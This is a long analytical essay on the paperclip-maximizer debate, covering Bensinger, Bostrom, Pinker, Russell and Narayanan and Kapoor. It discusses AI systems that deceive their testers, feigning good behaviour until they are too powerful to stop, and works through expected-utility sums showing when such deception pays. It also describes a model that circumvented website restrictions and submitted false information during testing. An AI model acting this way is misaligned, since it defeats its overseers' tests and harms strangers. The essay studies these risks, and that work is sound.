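A reader pointed out that the third student's expectation was fairly reasonable, because spreadsheets and some programming languages do work out the order of calculations automatically. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since somebody had to design those tools, but it does show that later programmers can rely on an ability built into their tools without understanding how it works. How much programmers have to write themselves therefore depends on what their tools can already do, and in 2008 no tool came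 close to understanding what people meant.

### Three ways to make a machine friendly

Jiro had said that programmers could prevent a disaster by telling the machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean". Bensinger treated this as one of three possible approaches:

1. Work out how sentences get their meaning, program the machine to follow the real meaning of its instructions, and then tell it to satisfy our preferences.
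2. Work out what a preference is, and program the machine to discover ours and satisfy them.
3. Work out what human beings prefer, and write those preferences into the machine.

Bensinger doubted that the first approach was the easiest, even though it seems to leave the hard work to the machine. Interpreting meaning may not be a single problem, because brains may store different kinds of content in different ways, and a program that interpreted one kind might be useless for another. The programmers might also need a detailed account of human values before the machine could interpret a word like "friendly", in which case they would have to do the work of the second approach anyway. Even if the two problems are separate, language could be the harder one, because it evolved recently and may be more of a jumble than our values are, or vary more from person to person. And even if language is easier,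 it could still be extraordinarily hard, because no short list of conditions captures what a sentence means.

He also pointed out that understanding an instruction doesn't settle how to carry it out. An assistant asked to get you a coffee as soon as possible may understand every word and still have to decide whether to push past the other people in line. A good assistant decides this by considering goals you have but didn't mention. A machine that gives those goals no weight could understand the request as well as you do and still carry it out badly.

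Most of these reasons are possibilities, and Bensinger presented them that way. They show that nobody had solved the problem of following instructions, but not that this problem is harder than the alternatives. The doubts about language are weaker now than the point about the assistant, because language models interpret ordinary requests well, although nobody has produced a general theory of meaning. But a machine that interprets a request well may still not do what was asked.

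A commenter who had built AI systems thought that telling a machine what to do in English might be safer than giving it a formal specification. Formal specifications are brittle, he argued, like a system of logic in which a single false premise lets you prove anything. If an instruction in English went wrong, he expected something more like Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so zealously that they leave them nothing to do, which would be grim but survivable. Bensinger replied that instructing a machine in English was just formal specification with an extra step at the start, and that he didn't see why the extra step would make it safer.

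Another commenter thought the extra step was dangerous. A machine told to "make everyone happy" maximizes whatever it currently takes those words to mean, so it could score higher by misreading them. It might decide that they meant "set your own score to the highest possible number". Someone answered that a paperclip maximizer would then have the same reason to rig its own count. A machine that judges each change by its present goal won't adopt a misreading, because by its present reading the misreading makes nobody happy. So the argument that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal also implies that an obedient machine would stay obedient. The answer is right about machines that judge changes this way, but it means that a great deal depends on how the machine first reads the instruction.

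### The seed AI and the superintelligence

Bensinger thought that the argument he most needed to explain was the one about timing. Jiro had a finished superintelligence in mind, which of course understands what people mean. But in the scenario they were discussing, humans write only the seed AI, the weaker program that improves itself into the superintelligence. The argument goes like this:

1. Programmers write the seed's goal at a time when they understand human values only partly.
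2. The seed rewrites itself many times, and judges each rewrite by the goal it has.
3. The goal therefore survives the rewriting, along with any mistakes in it.
4. The resulting superintelligence can see what the programmers should have written, but it will correct the mistake only if its goal already gives it a reason to.

Bensinger argued that the programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist until they have written the seed.

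One way around this would be to tell the seed to drop its original values and become friendly as soon as it is clever enough to know what that means. Bensinger answered that this instruction also has to be written in code, for a program that doesn't yet know what friendliness is. The programmers would have to give it signs for recognizing friendliness, and if one of those signs were slightly wrong, the seed would adopt the wrong values. Programmers who could describe the signs perfectly would already have solved the problem they wanted the machine to solve.

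Step 4 is hard to accept for anyone who expects a clever machine to correct itself. In an earlier discussion, a researcher at what is now MIRI gave an example that made it easier to accept. If you learned that you were a robot in disguise, built by a scientist to advance his own aims, you would probably not adopt his aims, because you would judge them by the values you already have. His opponent preferred to compare the machine to a person trying to live by God's law who wants above all to get it right. That describes an obedient machine well, but such a person wants to obey God before they start studying the law, and the dispute was about how a machine would come to want to obey its designers.

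Bensinger's argument rules out handing an unfriendly superintelligence the whole problem of designing a friendly one, but it doesn't rule out getting some help. One commenter suggested keeping the machine in a sealed box and asking it how to build a friendly one. When someone replied that a machine you could trust with that question would already be friendly, the first commenter answered, "You don't have to trust it, you just have to verify it." The next objection was that any machine able to design a friendly AI could also predict what people would do with its answer, and would give whichever answer served its own goal. Verifying works for a task such as factoring a large number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying. But to check a design for a friendly machine, people need a standard of friendliness, which they didn't have. They might still be able to check parts of the design.

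This mattered because Bensinger expected someone to build a seed before anyone had worked out friendliness. Far more researchers were working on general intelligence than on making it safe. Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, so shortsighted people have plenty of reasons to build it. A botched attempt at a friendly machine would also be more likely to get the intelligence right than the friendliness. He thought intelligence could improve in small steps, because a machine's results soon show whether it has become better at something, but he didn't see how to reward a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

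He also called friendliness an all-or-nothing target. A 2014 commentary on the website of IEET, the institute that published Loosemore's essay, quotes Yudkowsky's analogy for this, which is that dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90 percent similar to him. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who shared nearly all our values but didn't get bored as easily, and who might spend most of their resources replaying one excellent experience with slightly different colors.

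Even people fail this standard. Bensinger wrote that most humans with unlimited power would do harm without meaning to. One commenter objected that there would then be no such thing as a friendly human, and others accepted that conclusion. But Jiro had asked only for a machine that makes paperclips without killing anyone, which is a much lower standard. Bensinger's pessimism is easier to defend for a machine that will run the whole future than for one that will run a factory. He replied that a seed AI built to run a factory could end up running the whole future, whatever its programmers had planned.

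### Perverse instantiation

The best-known version of the reply is from the following year. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagined a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote human happiness and has to express it as a utility function. In chapter 8 he described one way this can go wrong, *perverse instantiation*, in which the machine achieves its goal by a route its programmers didn't foresee and would hate. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine may paralyze their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they make happiness the goal, it can put electrodes in people's pleasure centers.

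Bostrom raised the objection that a superintelligence would know this wasn't what anyone had in mind, and he accepted its premise: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make us happy, as the code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code. The machine would care what they meant only if knowing it helped achieve that final goal. For example, it might study what they meant so that it could pretend to share their goal until it was too powerful for them to stop.

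Jiro suggested asking the machine how it plans to fulfill a wish before making the wish. Bensinger's essay doesn't address this suggestion, but a machine that already has the wrong goal and understands its makers well knows which answers will reassure them. A comment on the essay gave an example in which people press a button to reward a machine for good behavior. This works while the machine is weak. When it is about as clever as they are, it has a reason to tell them that the rewards have made it moral. When it is much cleverer, it turns all the matter it can reach into reward-button circuitry.

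The IEET commentary warned that Bostrom's appeals to pretense limit what we can know. If a machine may be behaving well to deceive people, its good behavior is weaker evidence of safety, and it becomes hard to say what would count against Bostrom's fears. The commentary also noted that critics, including Loosemore, thought the argument relied on a style of AI that nobody had to build. Bostrom's answer does rely on programmers writing the goal before the machine has a good concept of happiness. If the machine already had that concept, they might be able to use it instead of their own definition.

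A commenter made a similar argument in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter. Bostrom had argued that even a machine with the goal of making just ten paperclips could be dangerous, because it could never be completely certain that there were ten and might use enormous resources checking. The commenter proposed telling it to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If the machine can't interpret the part about killing, he said, we have no reason to think it can interpret "make ten paperclips" either. He knew programmers wouldn't write the goal in English, but thought that anyone able to specify one part could specify the other.

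His argument is good if the machine acquires both concepts in the same way, such as by learning them from human language. It is weaker if programmers define a paperclip by its shape and alloy, as in Petersen's exception, because they can do that without knowing how to define the world going on as usual. It also doesn't show that the machine would give the two parts of the instruction equal weight.

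### What a 99 percent chance of an objection does to the sum

The difference between knowing and caring is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and its utility function counts paperclips. Plan A is to run a factory in the ordinary way, which will produce 1 million paperclips and upset nobody. Plan B is to melt down the city's cars and bridges as well, which will produce 10 million. The agent knows its designers well and is 99 percent sure that they would object to plan B. Assume for now that they can't do anything about it. The expected utility of plan B is then

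$$0.99 \times 10{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

Plan A scores 1 million, less than plan B, so the agent picks plan B. Its calculation includes what it knows about its designers, namely the 99 percent probability that they would object. But plan B produces the same number of paperclips whether they object or not, so the result would be the same if that probability were 1 percent.

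Now suppose that designers who object have a 95 percent chance of shutting the agent down before it makes anything. Plan B scores

$$0.99 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 595{,}000$$

The agent now picks plan A and looks considerate to its designers. But if their chance of stopping it falls below about 91 percent, it will go back to plan B. It may also think of a plan C, which is to behave well until they have only a 5 percent chance of stopping it and then melt down the bridges. If the delay means 1 million fewer paperclips, plan C scores about 8.6 million, far more than plan A. Bostrom described this pretense, and the agent needs an accurate model of its designers to carry it out.

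The other way to change the choice is to change the utility function. Suppose it subtracts a penalty $w$ whenever the agent does something that its designers object to. Plan B then scores

$$10{,}000{,}000 - 0.99\,w$$

With a penalty of 5 million, plan B scores 5.05 million and the agent still picks it. With a penalty of 20 million, plan B scores minus 9.8 million and the agent runs the factory. The agent's understanding now affects its choice. If it had put the chance of an objection at only 10 percent, plan B would have scored 8 million and the bridges would be gone. Jiro was right about a machine like this, which behaves better when it understands people better.

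A large enough gain can still outweigh a fixed penalty. If plan B produced a billion paperclips, a penalty of 20 million would hardly matter. To be safe, the designers would have to make their objections outweigh any number of paperclips, which is close to Loosemore's proposal to rank permission above efficiency. They would also have to define an objection. If the code counts only the protests people make, the agent can avoid the penalty by preventing anyone from protesting, much as the Outcome Pump did with its button.

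### Which argument the reply answers

Bensinger's reply directly addresses the programming dilemma by explaining why the machine's knowledge isn't enough and why getting the machine to act on it takes work. It doesn't show that the work is too hard. A machine with the right term in its utility function would behave as Jiro expected, as the last version of the agent shows.

Loosemore's complaint that the essay answered something he had never argued was largely justified. When a commenter assumed that he wanted to tell a machine in English to make people happy, he replied that he was criticizing a scenario other people had described, not proposing a way to motivate a machine. But a reader of his long exchange with Bensinger found that Loosemore kept accusing Bensinger of missing the point and made little effort to answer Bensinger's argument. The reader suggested that Bensinger might have understood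 Loosemore and disagreed.

The two sides came closest to the real disagreement in the exchange about goals X and Z. In Loosemore's story, the machine describes the results it wants, X, and people agree that its code matches the description. Then one day the code calls for an action that violates everything in the description. His opponent replied that things had gone wrong before that day, because the goal in the code had been Z all along and the code was too complicated for the programmers to check. The machine might have been lying when it described its goal as X, or it might have been too weak to describe the goal well. It might also have given a simplified description at the programmers' request, because the full one would have taken days.

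Loosemore put off discussing insincere machines because he and his opponent had to keep to somebody else's scenario, in which the machine sincerely pursues X. He also doubted that the scenario allowed the machine to rewrite its own goal code, since a machine that could do that might have "any motivation whatsoever". His opponent asked where the scenario's author had said that the goal code started out correct, and replied that they should instead put off discussing the sincere machine until somebody had worked out how to build it.

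Loosemore was right about the scenario as people had told it, and his opponent was right that programmers can't make a machine want something just by stipulating that it does. The wording of the debate made it easy to miss that both could be right. In 2014 Loosemore described his target as predictions that machines will do terrible things "even if they are programmed to be friendly to humans". The phrase could mean that the programmers succeeded in making the machines friendly, or only that they tried.

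If the designers only tried to give the machine goal X, it may be pursuing a different goal, Z. But Z has to agree with X in every situation the designers have looked at, or they would have noticed the difference. That rules out most goals, including any that would have led the machine to misbehave openly while it was still weak.

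## The popular claim that nobody would build such a machine

Steven Pinker's first objection, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is about how the people who built a powerful machine would behave, whereas Loosemore and Jiro had argued about how the machine would behave. In *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt adapted from the book for Popular Science, he describes the standard disasters. A machine meant to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, another turns the reachable universe into paperclips, and a third puts everyone on the dopamine drip that Marcus had written about. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises he finds absurd. One is that humans could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and still give it "control of the universe without testing how it works". The other is that a brilliant machine would misunderstand what people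 meant, which concerns the machine's intelligence rather than its builders.

Pinker thinks engineers will treat AI like any other technology, developing it in small steps, designing it to satisfy several conditions at once, testing it before use, and continuing to adjust it afterwards. His advice on a computer that really was malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof was "Don't build one."

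Pinker made the point again in a January 2019 letter, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker granted that a system designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but said this was why nobody would put one into use. He wrote that people never build complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences: "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard".

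In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker added that Western societies around 1900 tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. People then came to value human life more, and governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs. Death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker complained that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened and engineers would one morning "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

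The claim that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer combines three claims: that nobody would give a powerful machine a single goal, that testing would catch a bad goal, and that nobody would hand control to the machine. Pinker could be right that nobody would order a machine to make paperclips and still be wrong about testing or control.

### Whether anyone would choose a single goal

The claim that nobody would choose such a goal assumes that somebody chooses a machine's goals. In the popular version of the story somebody does, and Pinker is right about that version, as Yudkowsky agrees.

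In Yudkowsky's own version, nobody chose paperclips as the machine's goal. The good sense of a company's engineers is evidence about which goals they would pick, but much weaker evidence about which goals their training procedure will produce. So this part of Pinker's claim refutes only scenarios in which somebody chose the goal.

In June 2020 Pinker debated Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, on a podcast transcribed in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker said that even stupid artifacts serve several goals, since a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the distinction between one goal and many "a complete red herring", because however many goals a machine has, they add up to one ranking of possible futures, and the danger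 lies in whatever that ranking leaves out. For example, lists of things that people value never mention the color of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Russell added that an optimizer will typically push the things missing from its list to extremes, because that gets it a little more of the things on the list. A small example shows how. Suppose a machine divides 100 acres among factories ($x$), farms ($y$) and parks ($z$), and its programmers have given it two goals, with diminishing returns on each:

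$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y + z = 100$$

The best plan is 50 acres of factories, 50 acres of farms and no parks, which scores about 14.1. Keeping ten acres of park would lower the score to about 13.4, and keeping even one acre would lower it a little, so the machine keeps none. Nobody told it to get rid of parks, and it doesn't dislike them. If the programmers add $\sqrt{z}$ to the formula, where $z$ is the number of acres of park, each use gets a third of the land, but they have to think of parks first.

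Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal, which is true of the stories he listed. But his own example of the car fits Russell's argument well. Americans had been driving for about eighty years before manufacturers began routinely fitting catalytic converters, in the 1975 model year, and they did so because of clean-air law. Competent engineers had left them out for so long because exhaust mostly harmed people other than the buyer, and it took decades for preventing that harm to become a design requirement.

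Russell also described a case in which competent people had chosen a bad goal. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, had told him that only very stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximizing clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he replied, "because it was the incorrect objective." The exchange, as Russell tells it, supports both sides. Facebook did deploy a bad objective to an enormous number of people, but it also noticed and replaced it, as Pinker would expect. Facebook could replace it because the recommendation system did nothing to prevent the change.

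### Whether testing would catch the fault

The claim about testing is Pinker's best answer to Yudkowsky because it doesn't depend on where a goal came from. Testers watch what a machine does, so they could catch a goal produced by training as easily as one a programmer mistyped. But the claim holds only if a bad goal affects the machine's behavior noticeably during the tests.

For most technology, it is reasonable to assume that a system that passes its tests will keep working. If a bridge carries forty loaded trucks in a trial, it will carry them the following week. Russell doubted that this assumption holds for AI, first because testing can miss faults even in ordinary hardware. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuitry. Trying to prove mathematically that the circuit was correct would have exposed the fault, but arithmetic is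 unusually easy to specify. A similar proof for a powerful AI would have to cover the machine and the world together, including all the ways the machine could use the world to achieve its objective.

Another difficulty is that people have to test a system that is weaker, or has less power, than the one they eventually rely on. Russell had raised this problem five years earlier in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He expected manufacturers to work hard on household robots, since one or two cases of a robot cooking the family cat would stop people buying them. But he didn't know whether systems that behaved well would keep behaving well as they became more intelligent, or whether they would need ever better descriptions of human values to "clean up all the loose ends".

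The land-planning machine has a flaw of this kind. Suppose its testers let it plan ten acres of empty land where nobody wants a park. It assigns five acres to factories and five to farms, and everyone is satisfied. The testers could repeat the trial a thousand times without learning that parks are missing from the formula. This involves no deception, because the flaw affects the plan only when the land has a park on it.

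Tests are less likely to catch a machine that understands them. The agent in Bostrom's account behaves well until its makers can no longer stop it, so it would pass their tests just as a trustworthy machine would. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a bad goal, and that a system with a good goal passes 99 percent of the time. If a system with a bad goal passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a bad goal to about 2 percent. If a system with a bad goal can work out what the testers want to see, and also passes 99 percent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10 percent.

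Testing can still be useful. Testers can vary the conditions, disguise the test, or examine the system's internal workings, and experiments can investigate how often trained systems fake good behavior during tests. But Pinker's argument requires both that people will test the system and that the tests will be informative about situations the testers can't safely create.

Pinker's accident statistics support his argument only in part. The 95 percent fall is measured from a peak, and there was a peak because industrial societies killed and maimed people for decades before they changed their practices. By Pinker's own account, governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, so they needed many accidents, each small enough for society to survive and count. This history is good evidence about how people will deal with AI that gives bad medical advice or crashes cars, but people could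 not learn this way from an accident that killed everyone.

In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings. People could then restrict further development or work out how to make the machines safe. His larger disagreement with Pinker was about whether people would take these steps if nobody had talked about the danger beforehand.

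### Whether anyone would hand over control

If people never gave a machine much power, its goals would hardly matter, whether they were written by someone or emerged in training. Pinker thinks an AI with the goal of taking over would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligence that has just designed a faster chip for itself. Manufacturing the chip would take a fabrication plant with airlocks and specialized equipment, materials from all over the world, and a great deal of electricity. The people it threatened would have to supply all of this.

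People might build such a machine for ordinary commercial reasons. Control could pass to machines gradually if thousands of organizations each handed over a purchasing department or a power station because the machine did the job better. Russell's example was the software that selects what billions of people read on social media every day, even though it is very simple and, as he put it, doesn't know that human beings exist.

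Competition makes this more likely because a company that releases a system early gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the risk. Suppose an early release would earn a company $10 billion, with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 billion and the release looks profitable. Its managers can calculate this correctly, care about their reputation, and still release the system.

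Pinker came close to making this argument himself. The computer scientist Danny Hillis compares a corporation to an algorithm with a badly chosen objective, and Russell borrowed this idea to say that the fossil fuel industry had outwitted the human race. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people want energy, fossil fuels are the easiest way to get it, and "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". His explanation is better, but it describes sensible people doing serious harm for a century because the damage fell on others. An AI company could easily be in the same position.

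Competition can also reward caution, as with the robot and the cat, because buyers punish visible faults that embarrass the manufacturer. But they can't punish a fault that appears only after the system has become much more capable, and testing is likely to miss such faults too.

Russell and Pinker drew different lessons from nuclear power. Russell pointed out that the Japanese nuclear industry was sophisticated and cared about safety, yet still had the Fukushima accident. Pinker thought that people had reacted far too strongly to nuclear accidents, and that abandoning nuclear power had made climate change harder to deal with. He feared that talk of extinction would provoke a similar overreaction to AI, and would occupy clever people who could be working on pandemics or nuclear war. That is a reasonable worry about the harm false alarms can do, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody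 would build a dangerous machine, since Fukushima's engineers built the reactors without intending an accident.

### The quarrel over Russell's bridges

Pinker had cited Russell in support of his own view. In the Popular Science excerpt, he quotes Russell as saying that nobody in civil engineering talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because "They just call it 'building bridges.'" Pinker adds that, likewise, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI. A reader would take Russell to mean that safety is already part of the job and nobody needs to worry about it separately.

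Russell has made the comparison with a different purpose. The slides for his January 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), end with open questions, including "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" The remark about civil engineers comes directly underneath. In earlier slides, he calls for researchers to redirect the whole field towards provably beneficial systems. In that talk, at least, Russell was saying that AI research *ought* to resemble civil engineering, which implies that it didn't yet. Pinker took his wording from an interview, so the slides don't settle what Russell meant on that occasion, but they fit what he was saying elsewhere at the time.

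Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, attacked Pinker's chapter on the subject in the online magazine Salon. *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019) reports that the book lists Russell among the AI experts who are publicly skeptical that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres compared this to calling Darwin a creationist, and when Torres asked Russell about it, Russell called it "an incorrect characterization". Torres didn't discuss the bridge remark, but did correct another statement that bears on Pinker's argument that nobody would build the machine. Pinker had said that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build an artificial general intelligence, partly because it would be "commercially dubious". Torres replied that there were at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches.

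Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician, sided with Torres in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*. He had sat on a panel with Pinker in Brussels in October 2017, and he complained that Pinker had repeated his old errors there and added new ones, including one that Häggström had tried to prevent minutes earlier.

Pinker answered Torres in a letter to Coyne. He said that Russell's article worrying about paperclips also says "there are reasons for optimism" and lists five. Pinker saw these as reasons why the fears were misconceived from the start. He accused Russell of a "two-step" common among people who spread fear about AI, in which they imagine an outlandish technology without the obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards, to which Pinker replied, "Well, yes; that's the point."

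He seems to have meant a short essay that Russell wrote for the website Edge in 2015. It does list five reasons for optimism:

1. People have left an enormous record of what they do and how they feel about it, from which machines could learn human values.
2. Machines can share what they learn.
3. Companies have strong economic reasons to solve the problem.
4. Learning human values doesn't look harder in principle than learning about the rest of the world.
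5. Designers could make a machine uncertain about human values and averse to risk, so that it would consult people at length before doing anything serious.

These are reasons to think that researchers can solve the problem if they work on it. The last proposes a kind of machine that people weren't generally building, which Russell called "a change in the goals of AI". In the same essay, he warned of "perhaps even species-ending problems" if machines with the wrong values become more capable than people. Pinker could reasonably find these reasons more convincing than Russell did, but giving them doesn't make Russell a skeptic.

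The complaint about the two-step is fair against anyone who describes a machine without safeguards and calls the description a forecast. Russell said in the 2020 debate that the paperclip story isn't a forecast, and that Bostrom doesn't regard it as a likely way for the human race to end. The story shows what follows from a particular way of designing machines, so that people will choose another way. Pinker's Cuisinart has a guard because somebody once imagined a finger in the blades, so the guard doesn't show that the worry was unnecessary.

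Russell gave essentially this reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, he writes that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of "people pointing to possible failure modes and finding ways to prevent them". Pinker was therefore citing the culture of safety as a reason to ignore people who were practicing it. Russell adds that in AI "the standard model is the failure mode", where the standard model is building a machine to pursue a fixed objective that people have specified. His argument is thus mainly about goals that people choose, and his reply to Pinker doesn't depend on goals that emerge by accident in training.

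Pinker quoted the bridge remark to Russell when they met in 2020, but Russell didn't respond to it. Later in the conversation, Pinker conceded that perhaps he had "overestimated the common sense of the AI community" and that researchers did need a warning against building a machine that optimizes one thing whatever the consequences. He still thought that flooded towns and compulsory cancer experiments were too far from real engineering to help anyone make AI safe.

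### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have since made a more careful case for Pinker's conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because organizations adapt slowly to new technology, however fast it improves.

Narayanan and Kapoor address the paperclip maximizer directly, using the example of a robot asked to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that lacked common sense would fail long before it was given an important job. They regard this as a basic feature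 of how organizations adopt technology, so they don't have to assume that engineers are especially wise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument improves on Pinker's in two ways. First, it applies whether or not someone chose the robot's goal, since the robot's owner will object to theft either way. Second, they recommend ordinary precautions that would help even if a system's goals turned out to be bad, such as limiting what it can access, monitoring it, and keeping the means to shut it down.

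The argument works best for faults that show up in small jobs. It is weaker for the land planner, which performs perfectly until it gets a park, and for a system that behaves well in order to win promotion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the second case and treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers can address during development and after release. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how well future engineers will do. They also think that whether competition reduces safety depends on the industry and how governments regulate it, a more cautious claim than that nobody would release a dangerous system.

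### Tests on the live internet

In their account, as in Pinker's, a system has to pass tests before it gets access to anything important. But testing is hard to separate from access when the job involves the outside world. Suppose a company wants to know how well its model runs errands on the web, and tests it on the live internet because a mock-up would be a poor substitute. During the test, the model meets a restriction on somebody's website, works around it instead of stopping, and submits a form full of false information.

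Pinker's rule is to test first and give access afterwards. In this example the test itself gives the model access, so it can affect strangers while its makers are still finding out how it behaves. This can happen simply because people at the company find the live internet useful for testing, even if none of them is foolish or wants false forms. They may not notice straight away what the model did there.

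A model that merely pushes too hard to finish its assigned task would also work around restrictions, so the report is not evidence that Claude has a single final goal, or any lasting goal of its own. The incidents came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, so they also don't show a system passing its tests and then turning on people after release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably count the report in their favor, because the harm was small and Anthropic found the behavior, published it and withdrew the access. But Anthropic withdrew the access after the model had acted, which is tolerable only while the model's actions are minor.

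## The popular claim that such a machine would be stupid

In the Popular Science excerpt, Pinker also objects to the machine itself. He says the disaster stories need an AI clever enough to turn one element into another and alter people's brains, yet foolish enough to cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He compares it to a robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Grab the waiter" and lifts the maître d' over its head.

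### A prediction and a definition

This objection combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction is that a machine capable of rewiring a brain will also work out what people mean by their instructions. The definition comes from Pinker, who writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. By that definition, a machine that pursues paperclips and ignores everything else isn't intelligent, whatever it can do. In the letter that Coyne published on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker wrote that a machine with only one goal would be artificial but "not in the least bit I". ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints a passage in which he calls such a system "artificially stupid".

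The prediction has held up fairly well so far. Today's language models interpret "Kill the light" correctly, and the people who worry about paperclip maximizers agree that a superintelligence would understand its makers. But they don't think the disasters come from misunderstanding. Pinker's own retelling suggests that they don't, since he describes the machine at the dam as flooding a town, "not caring about the people who drowned". A machine can be indifferent to whether people drown without having misunderstood anything. In the ArtsJournal passage, Pinker calls the machine "oblivious" to every goal except paperclips, which is ambiguous. It could mean that the machine is remarkably ignorant and doesn't know that people object to becoming paperclips, or that it knows and is ruthless enough to give their objection no weight.

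The prediction also fits badly with Pinker's own account of intelligence, which he calls "a contraption of gadgets". He means that a mind consists of separate modules, each with knowledge about a particular kind of problem, and he describes the AI systems of the 2010s as idiot savants. On this account, a machine could have superb gadgets for chemistry and very poor ones for conversation, so it wouldn't be absurd for a brilliant machine to bungle a simple request. Pinker would do better to say that such a machine couldn't take over the world, because that would require dealing with people.

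Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made roughly that point in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He argued that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, since an obviously amoral machine would be at a great disadvantage. Given that understanding, he found it hard to see any technical difficulty in getting the machine to follow the same morality. He proposed giving it a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that they would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate their preferences.

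MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers Davis much as Bensinger had answered Jiro, by arguing that understanding human morality doesn't make a machine moral. Davis's rule is sensible, and it looks easier to apply now that machines learn from text what people approve of, but somebody still has to get the machine to follow it.

### Whether goals are extraneous to intelligence

Earlier in the Popular Science excerpt, Pinker defines intelligence differently. In response to the fear that clever machines would want to enslave us, he says intelligence is "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". He adds that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", because being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which his opponents use to argue that a paperclip maximizer is possible.

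Pinker's illustration is even closer to the paperclip maximizer. The shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip are blobby altruists who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat, and Pinker says a designed AI could just as easily think like them. Almost any other creature would think the shmoos' goal insane, yet he describes them as clever in pursuing it. It is hard to see why a machine couldn't be just as clever about making paperclips. Pinker repeated both of his conflicting statements almost word for word in his 2019 essay, so the conflict isn't a careless mistake.

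One charitable reading is that an agent's goals have nothing to do with its intelligence, but its skill at balancing them does. A student who can never fit studying around a job is bad at planning, whatever the student's ambitions. This view is consistent and sensible, but it doesn't make the paperclip maximizer stupid. The maximizer has only one final goal, so it has no conflicts between final goals to handle badly. It does have to balance instrumental goals, such as using steel for paperclips now or for a factory that will make more of them later, but if it did this badly, it would make fewer paperclips. To call it stupid for ignoring *our* goals, Pinker would have to count having certain goals as part of intelligence, and then goals would no longer be extraneous to it.

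Another reading uses a distinction from *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post separates the claim that nearly all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Pinker could accept the first claim and reject the second, arguing that a paperclip maximizer could exist but that engineers will build machines that balance many goals. He may well believe this, and it is consistent. But the argument then depends entirely on the claim that nobody would build the machine, and calling the machine stupid doesn't support it.

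Pinker's remark about extraneous goals has another problem, which Häggström had tried to explain to him at their panel in Brussels. Power is useful for nearly any final goal, so a clever machine may seek it as a means, although Pinker is right that it need not want power for its own sake. Even a shmoo that wanted to feed as many people as possible would have a use for more land and cooking equipment.

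### Brooks, Mitchell, Marcus and Davis

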